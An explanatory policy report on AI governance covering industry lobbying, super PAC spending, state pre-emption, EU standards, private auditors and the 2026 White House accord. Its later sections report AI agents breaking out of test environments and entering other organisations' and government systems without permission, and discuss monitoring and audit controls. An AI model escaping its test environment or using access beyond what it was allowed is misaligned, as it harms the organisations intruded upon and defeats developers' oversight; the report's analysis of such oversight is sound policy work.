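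In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grant-makers. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed interviewees a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. These were the most common answers.

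| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shaping which problems and remedies officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research and supporting academics with convenient views |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing favourable examples |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for executives and engineers |
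| Media capture | 7 | Paying for content or hosting events with news outlets |

Private initiatives belong mainly in the first row, agenda-setting. One interviewee worried that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments essentially set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

The counts show which channels experts considered important, not how often each one changed a law. Experts may also have mentioned some channels only because the list prompted them. Still, the answers are useful because the experts' concerns differed from the classic theory of capture, in which established companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Most feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed using policy to affect competition. Most also thought that US policy on general-purpose AI was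 not yet captured.

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a broader search for regulatory capture, in which researchers from four universities analysed news articles about major AI events and identified 27 patterns of influence. They compare these patterns with the methods of tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil companies. News reports are a convenient record of companies' tactics, but they provide much less evidence about whether a regulator would have acted differently without those tactics.

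### Lobbying in Brussels and Washington

In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told Congress that the United States should have an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The following month, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had been trying to weaken the EU's AI Act. The evidence came from European Commission files obtained through freedom of information requests, according to the article as reproduced by Practice Source.

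OpenAI argued in 2022 that the EU's AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI lobbied in the EU for the relaxation of regulation* (2023). That label would have brought strict duties. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* reports that some of the company's proposed amendments appeared in the version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023.

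A company can consistently want licences for very powerful future systems and lighter rules for a chatbot. But licensing was a proposal that Congress might never take up, while the AI Act was an actual bill that would cost OpenAI money. The final Act still regulated the company, because it created separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable.

Industry has much better access to officials than its critics do. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that companies and their associations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels that year, industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI with senior European Commission members. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, about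 a third more than two years earlier.

The clearest case of delay is also European. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years. That November the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The companies' requests probably contributed to this proposal, but the Commission also had a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late.

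OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so on US federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. The growth comes mostly from the newer companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as before, roughly $6.5 million and $5 million, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

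These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, including data centres and government contracts, and the money may be spent supporting a safety bill or opposing one. Some of the 2026 election spending was on the side of regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Two campaigns in the 2026 elections

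AI companies and their investors funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and uniform national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The other network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's advocacy group, Public First Action.

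Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the November elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, according to a tracker quoted in Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

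Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Even The Intercept's slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the race was 42% of everything the two networks spent in the primaries, according to the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

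Leading the Future could count Bores's defeat as a warning to other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules as one of the industry's aims. In the example, such a warning makes a law harder to win. But Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so his defeat doesn't show that industry money can remove a legislator. The winner's views make the defeat even less useful as a victory over regulation.

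The industry did badly in the November 2026 midterms. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that most Republicans supported by either network lost and that Democrats won control of Congress. Leading the Future had put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where a donation is more likely to buy goodwill than to change the result. Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

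Voters' hostility to data centres probably hurt these candidates, and Republicans did badly overall that night, so the results are not a clean test of either network's message. Money can also influence a politician who wins comfortably, and election results would not show that influence.

### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main policy goal is federal pre-emption of state AI laws. States have passed most of the country's AI laws, and companies complain that they may have to follow a different set in every state. This is a serious cost for a small company that sells the same software everywhere. A state's law can also affect people who have no vote there, since a developer is likely to train one model for the whole country and adapt it to the strictest state's rules.

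Opponents of pre-emption worry about losing state protections before Congress agrees on a replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The moratorium included no federal safety standard to replace state rules.

President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked for draft legislation to create a national framework, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

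An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits and threats to funding can make a state reluctant to pass one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

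The model of voluntary action helps explain why companies care so much about pre-emption. Suppose campaigners would have to spend 4 to win a law in a large state and 8 to win the same law in Congress. If states can act, companies must offer more than 6 voluntarily to avoid a law. If only Congress can act, they need to offer just over 2. Pre-emption without a federal standard would therefore remove state laws and also weaken the pressure on companies to act voluntarily.

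Pre-emption can still leave the public better off if the federal law is strong enough. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, which no state can do. The three-year limit in Obernolte and Trahan's House draft would give Congress a reason to revisit the issue, whereas a permanent ban on state laws would leave the public with whatever standard Congress first chose.

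Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive the Democrats' victory, but thinks the victory could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. If it does, the companies that spent the most to get a single national standard may get a stricter one than they wanted.

### Fellows paid by philanthropists

People who want strict AI safety rules also pay for influence. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, also funded Russell's centre at Berkeley. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to write parts of President Biden's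 executive order on AI.

Critics thought these fellows would draw officials' attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from present harms. They also suspected a commercial benefit, because strict licensing could favor the largest developers and the grant-maker had ties to some of them. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

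Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and that fellows work for the offices that host them. Congress also has few technical experts of its own, so an office that refuses a fellow may have to rely on lobbyists for explanations. This is a good argument for having fellows, but companies can use it too. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies helped pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association.

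Officials should treat both kinds of money with the same suspicion. Foundations differ in that they don't usually profit from the policies they prefer, but a cause can also bias people. A funder doesn't need to instruct its fellows, because it can choose ones who already agree with it. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation, which could mean better laws or weaker ones.

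The definition of capture used earlier requires critics to show that the fellows caused a policy that harmed the public. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it is hard to see how this favored them. The dependence on donors is still a problem. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for research. Their own study came from RAND and was funded by RAND's supporters, which illustrates how hard it is to find experts without a funder.

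### When companies ask for binding rules

Altman's call for licensing made many people suspect that OpenAI wanted to keep out smaller competitors. This is plausible because many compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%.

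However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for regulatory barriers against competition. Its greater concern is that other groups, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, might use a central AI regulator to protect themselves from competition by machines. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues also doubted that regulation matters much as a barrier to entry when training a single model costs a billion dollars.

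Barriers can arise without anyone planning them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty regulation can lead to capture, because officials who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it. Those companies may sincerely recommend their own practices because they know them best.

A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a simpler explanation for companies' requests. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its costs hardly change while its competitors have to catch up. This fits Anthropic's support for SB 53, since the company was already publishing a safety framework. But the public also benefits if less careful developers have to publish one, and the law does little to keep out start-ups because it exempts smaller companies from its main duties.

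A company's request for a rule that would change its own behaviour is a better sign of sincerity. Amodei's proposal to make developers wait before using a more powerful model to help build the next one would change Anthropic's behaviour, because the wait would be several times longer than the one Anthropic is trying on its own. The rule could still favour the leading companies, since a company three months ahead will probably stay three months ahead if every developer has to wait equally long. But all developers would have more time to find out whether their models are safe.

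## Can standards bodies and private auditors do a regulator's work?

Extra time to check a model helps only if the people checking it are competent, and governments employ few such people. The European Union has therefore asked private standards bodies to work out what much of its AI Act means in practice, while several American states are turning to private auditors. Both groups can supply expertise that regulators lack, but companies help to write the standards and usually pay the auditors.

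### How a private standard gains legal effect

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, are general. Under Article 9, for example, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, are largely responsible for making such words precise. Their earlier standards in support of EU law dealt with the safety of products such as toys and medical devices.

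The European Commission explained the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. Experts from the national bodies then write a draft in a joint committee called JTC 21. Outsiders can comment on the draft, and the national members normally hold a final vote before CEN and CENELEC publish it. The standard has no legal effect until the Commission reviews it, is satisfied with it, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

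From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard obeys the parts of the Act that the standard covers. This is called a "presumption of conformity". A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law. Most companies will probably find it easier to follow the standard.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), its rules on matters such as governance and documentation help companies show that they comply with Article 17 of the Act. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can follow EN 18286 and gain the presumption for Article 17, but not for the requirements that the software be accurate and treat women fairly, which are in other articles.

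For most high-risk systems, a private committee writes the detailed rules, the company assesses its own compliance with them, and public authorities step in only if they suspect a problem.

### Late standards delayed the law

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. EN 18286 took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards were still in development that month.

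The first standard for the AI Act took nearly three and a half years from the Commission's request, slightly longer than the whole Act took from proposal to publication, even though people often defend private rule-making as faster than legislation.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked in October 2025 for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a real flaw that a critic had already pointed out.

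The delay also affected the law. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators named the late standards as one reason why compliance was more burdensome than expected. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Commission could have saved time by accepting an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. It refused because "risk" means something fundamentally different in that standard than in the Act. A company managing its own risks may worry mainly about lawsuits or lost customers, whereas the Act is about harm to other people.

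By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the EU's Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. That same month, it proposed replacing the regulation that governs European standard-setting in every industry (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

### Who holds the drafting seats?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts' employers, and their code of conduct restricts participants from naming one another. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who claimed to take part in JTC 21. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 of them. Companies employed 54 and consultancies 24, or 55% in total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13 from civil society.

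In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged to the group that industry supplied most of the participants. It later told the Ombudsman that, in a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The two accounts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants, who do not have to disclose their clients. If Corporate Europe Observatory had classified the 24 consultants in its count as independent, the corporate share would have been 38%.

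A headcount can also understate a large company's influence. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make nearly the same point, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part for a long time, said that drafting often begins with an empty page. A company with an internal policy can offer it as the first text, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

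The Commission defends industry's role because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how companies build the systems, and because companies will be the main users of the standards. Engineers must be able to apply a standard for it to protect anyone. The EU also funds groups that represent other interests, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation, though these sums cover standards of every kind. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, so the largest companies do not hold every important post.

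The Commission has some control over the outcome too. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 is the best sign that this control is real, because JTC 21's chair says global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones.

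Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy and imbalance. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

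Better representation would not settle every question, because some are political. Engineers can work out how to measure whether a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, but they have no special authority to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show respect for fundamental rights. Shrishak warns that a company could follow every step in a bias standard and still cause harm. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting the limits themselves and leaving the measurement methods to the committee.

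### Regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies a larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve those results.

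A government might set a maximum rate of serious accidents for self-driving cars. One private regulator might inspect the software while another monitored the cars on the road. The government could compare the accident rates of the companies each regulator supervised, so it would not need to know in advance which method was better.

Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring results. That should work for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but it works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose the companies under a careful regulator have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a careless one have a 2% chance. After five years, the careful regulator has about a 98% chance of a clean record and the careless one about 90%. The government would probably see two clean records, and the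 careless regulator might well be cheaper. For catastrophic risks, officials would have to judge the private regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise they hoped those regulators would provide.

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related arrangement for the United States, in which a public-private partnership would set standards and a market of auditors would check compliance. The proposal is based on interviews with industry leaders and members of Congress and an analysis of 150 AI bills.

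### What became of the verification bills

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a version of this idea. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill, and Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for "independent verification organisations", sponsored it. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have approved these private bodies. A developer certified by one of them could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by its AI.

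Such a defence gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme. A company cannot easily predict what a court will consider reasonable care, and a certificate would reduce that uncertainty, much as the presumption of conformity does in Europe. But injured people could lose compensation because a verifier was careless. The defence also makes lenient verifiers more attractive, since their certificates would give the same protection as those from strict verifiers.

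Legislators then changed who would supervise the verifiers. One version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 813*, would have had a new state commission approve them. By August 2026, the legislature's *SB 813* gave that job to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, and required each verifier to report every year to the agency and the legislature. The bill passed on 30 August, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed it in September along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

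Fathom also promoted the model in other states. When Virginia's governor signed SB 384 in April 2026, Fathom (2026) called Virginia the first state to advance the framework through legislation. The law only tells a state commission to evaluate the idea, although LegiList's *SB 384* (2026) summarises the law as a licensing scheme for verifiers. The bill passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, but it is easier to win votes for a study than for a regulator.

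On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have suitable experience, receive all the materials it needs, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). Most of the law applies from January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

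| Measure | Who approves the verifiers? | Must developers hire one? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia SB 384 | Nobody yet | No | Signed in April 2026 as a study |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A voluntary pilot, with safety standards set by the state | No | Passed by the legislature, according to Fathom |
| Illinois SB 315 | The law sets conditions for independence and experience | Yes, every year | Signed in July 2026 |
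| California SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency | SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, contains no such duty | Signed in September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | The federal government | Yes, if they are large frontier developers | Discussion draft of June 2026 |

California has created a supply of approved verifiers, and Illinois has created demand for audits. The federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan would do both. Airia, which sells AI governance software, reports that the draft would require an audit every six months.

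### Who checks frontier developers now?

Most outside checks today are tests that developers voluntarily arrange for particular models. An auditor in the accountant's sense would compare what a company does with what it has promised or what the law requires, and would look at its records and staff as well as its models.

METR, the Berkeley non-profit that helped Anthropic design its early safety tests, is the best-known independent tester. It is funded mainly by donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Developers decide how much access it gets. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve METR's report. Anthropic has since given METR and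 other evaluators the "employee-like access" described earlier.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to make real audits normal. It develops and promotes standards for auditors but does not plan to become an auditing firm. Its proposed levels of assurance run from brief tests with limited access to checks thorough enough for governments to rely on in a treaty.

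*Fortune* reported at AVERI's launch that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its backers included Coefficient Giving, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products. The insurer's interest is encouraging, because an insurer loses money when an auditor misses a problem. Fathom also sponsors the bills that would create work for verifiers.

Governments test models too. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it does not need developers' fees. But ministers set it up without a legal power to demand access to models, and it has relied on companies to agree.

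Access can therefore influence a tester much as a fee does. A non-profit that takes no money from a developer still needs permission to test the next model, and a harsh report could make that permission harder to get. There is no good evidence on how much this affects AI evaluators, but an experiment in another industry measured what happens when auditors depend on the companies they inspect.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

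The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Factories traditionally chose and directly paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years with the regulator's help (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

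The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules. Each factory under the new rules received a randomly assigned auditor. A common pool paid the auditors a fixed rate, so a factory could not reward a favourable report. Other technicians remeasured a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

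The old system produced largely false reports. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that some auditors invented numbers that would pass.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some firms audited factories in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules. This suggests that incentives caused the false reports, since a firm would be equally competent at every factory.

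The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest improvement given how widely emissions varied between factories. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audit system.

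The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. AI audits would also be harder to check than smoke measurements, which a second technician can repeat, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

### When a developer picks and pays its own auditor

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million from a developer and expects to lose the contract if it reports a serious violation. If it hides the violation and someone finds out, it will lose a licence worth $10 million. With a 5% chance of discovery, hiding the violation costs the auditor $500,000 on average, while reporting it costs $2 million. Reporting costs less only when the chance of discovery exceeds 20%.

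If a public agency assigns the auditor and pays it a fixed fee, the auditor no longer loses anything by reporting honestly, so even a 5% chance of being caught in a false report is a reason to tell the truth. Random assignment and repeat checks therefore work better together than either does alone.

The American measures only partly fix auditors' dependence on developers. Illinois sets conditions for independence, and the federal draft would add a licence that the auditor could lose, but under both, developers would still hire their own auditors. The same weakness could affect the outside auditors that the six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire.

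A government could copy Gujarat's audit system fairly cheaply. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an agency would choose among licensed auditors. If ten developers each had two audits a year, the agency could repeat a fifth of the audits by doing only four. It would need a few very good specialists rather than enough staff to inspect every developer.

Developers could reasonably object that a random draw might assign a specialist in biological weapons to a case that is mainly about computer security. They also have to protect model weights and trade secrets, and each new auditor adds a risk of leaks. An agency could deal with much of this by matching auditors to the subject and vetting them before the draw. The shortage of qualified auditors is more serious. With only three or four on the list, each would expect to deal with the same developers again, perhaps as future employers,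 and would have some reason to stay friendly.

### The powers that only a state has

Supporters of private governance argue that it is quick, flexible and able to cross borders. Hemphill and Longstreet make this case in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* and want governments to let industries define their own best practices. They point out that a company can adopt or revise a code faster than a legislature can change a law, and that people can follow an international standard without any country imposing its rules on another.

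Europe's late standards show that private bodies can be slow when many parties have to agree. A single company can act quickly, whether to improve a rule or to weaken it. Anthropic narrowed its definition of a highly capable model less than five months after publishing it.

Expertise is a stronger argument for private oversight. People who test models every day will notice weaknesses that a general inspector would miss, and private organisations can usually pay them more than a government can. Competition between auditors could also improve their methods, provided that customers want accurate answers, as an insurer or a hospital buying an AI system generally does. A developer that only needs a certificate may not care whether the audit is accurate.

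Hemphill and Longstreet acknowledge that private governance lacks effective enforcement. If a developer refuses to give a private auditor a document, the auditor can only resign or record the refusal. The EU's AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and fine the companies it supervises, including repeatedly until they comply. Its powers also cover companies that decline to join a private scheme, including Meta, which refused to sign the Code of Practice.

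These powers are of little use without people who know what to ask for. In the July 2026 regulation, EU legislators wrote that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with in-depth expertise, subject to the EU's budget.

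## Can the White House accord of 2026 stand in for a law?

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office. Instead, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a page of voluntary promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump wants federal agencies to use for all AI.) The companies agreed to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, and hire outsiders to check it too. They signed ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' computers.

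### The executive order of June 2026

The administration had already set up one voluntary scheme that year. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared to be good at finding flaws in software. In *Trump killed his own AI order*, O'Brien (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it. Officials then drafted an executive order under which developers could let the government examine such models early. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony.

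In the earlier draft, the government asked developers for 90 days' access. People in the industry wanted closer to two weeks, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. In the signed order, the government asks for up to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration dropped the draft after companies complained of overregulation, which is good evidence that they influenced the text. But Trump's worry about China also favored lighter regulation, while some of his allies, including Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders, had urged him to sign and wanted more oversight of frontier models, according to Gizmodo.

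Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". Officials help choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details with developers.

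The order gives officials no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming. It states only that nothing in the relevant section authorises agencies to require licences. This is narrower than the ban Defense One reports, and it leaves Congress free to create a licence later.

The administration thinks this restraint is an advantage. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government should partner with innovators rather than stifle them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. So did Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, but he complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". He probably meant Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked.

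Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried about how much discretion it gave the NSA's director. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" this discretion against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic. A mandatory scheme with published criteria would burden developers more but protect them better from this kind of favouritism.

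The criteria were still secret on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework that agencies had drawn up under the order. The groups ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework for national security. But they argued that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules.

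Their letter also warns that the framework contains "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". The order gives no such power, but agencies might exercise it informally, and outsiders cannot find out while the framework is secret. Keeping the hacking tests classified makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them or an attacker could learn from them. There is much less reason to keep secret how long a review takes, who makes the decision, or whether a company can appeal.

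### What went wrong that summer

The June order covers models that are nearly ready for release outside the company, but the failures that followed the order occurred at an earlier stage of development, while companies were testing their models.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July of the break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs was the first of several. Meta reported its own incident in early August. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). That month, the trade publication Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

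On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings from staff months before the break-ins. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, the executives had pressed for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks, as Duball recounts. If this is right, staff had noticed the danger but could not get the executives to act on it. A second team of internal checkers would not have helped much unless it could overrule those executives or appeal to someone above them.

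The incidents came at an awkward time for the administration, five weeks before the midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### The accord, line by line

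Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" have four layers of controls and audits. "Should" is weaker than "will" or "must", so a company could argue that it had good reasons to do something else.

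**Internal controls.** Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) during both training and deployment. The monitoring should cover dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This clause deals directly with the summer's incidents. Its weak point is the word "unintended", because a company that tells its agents to attack a test network has to define exactly where the test ends, and the accord does not explain how.

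Each company should have a separate **internal review team** to check that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any faults. The accord does not guarantee the team's independence from the executives who oversee product launches, which is the protection OpenAI's staff seem to have lacked.

Under the accord, an independent external auditor should assess whether a company's controls are working, which is narrower than assessing whether they are good enough. If a company's only control were a weekly check of its agents' logs, an auditor could report that the control worked as long as an employee did the check every week. Under the draft law by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, auditors would also judge whether a developer's framework was adequate.

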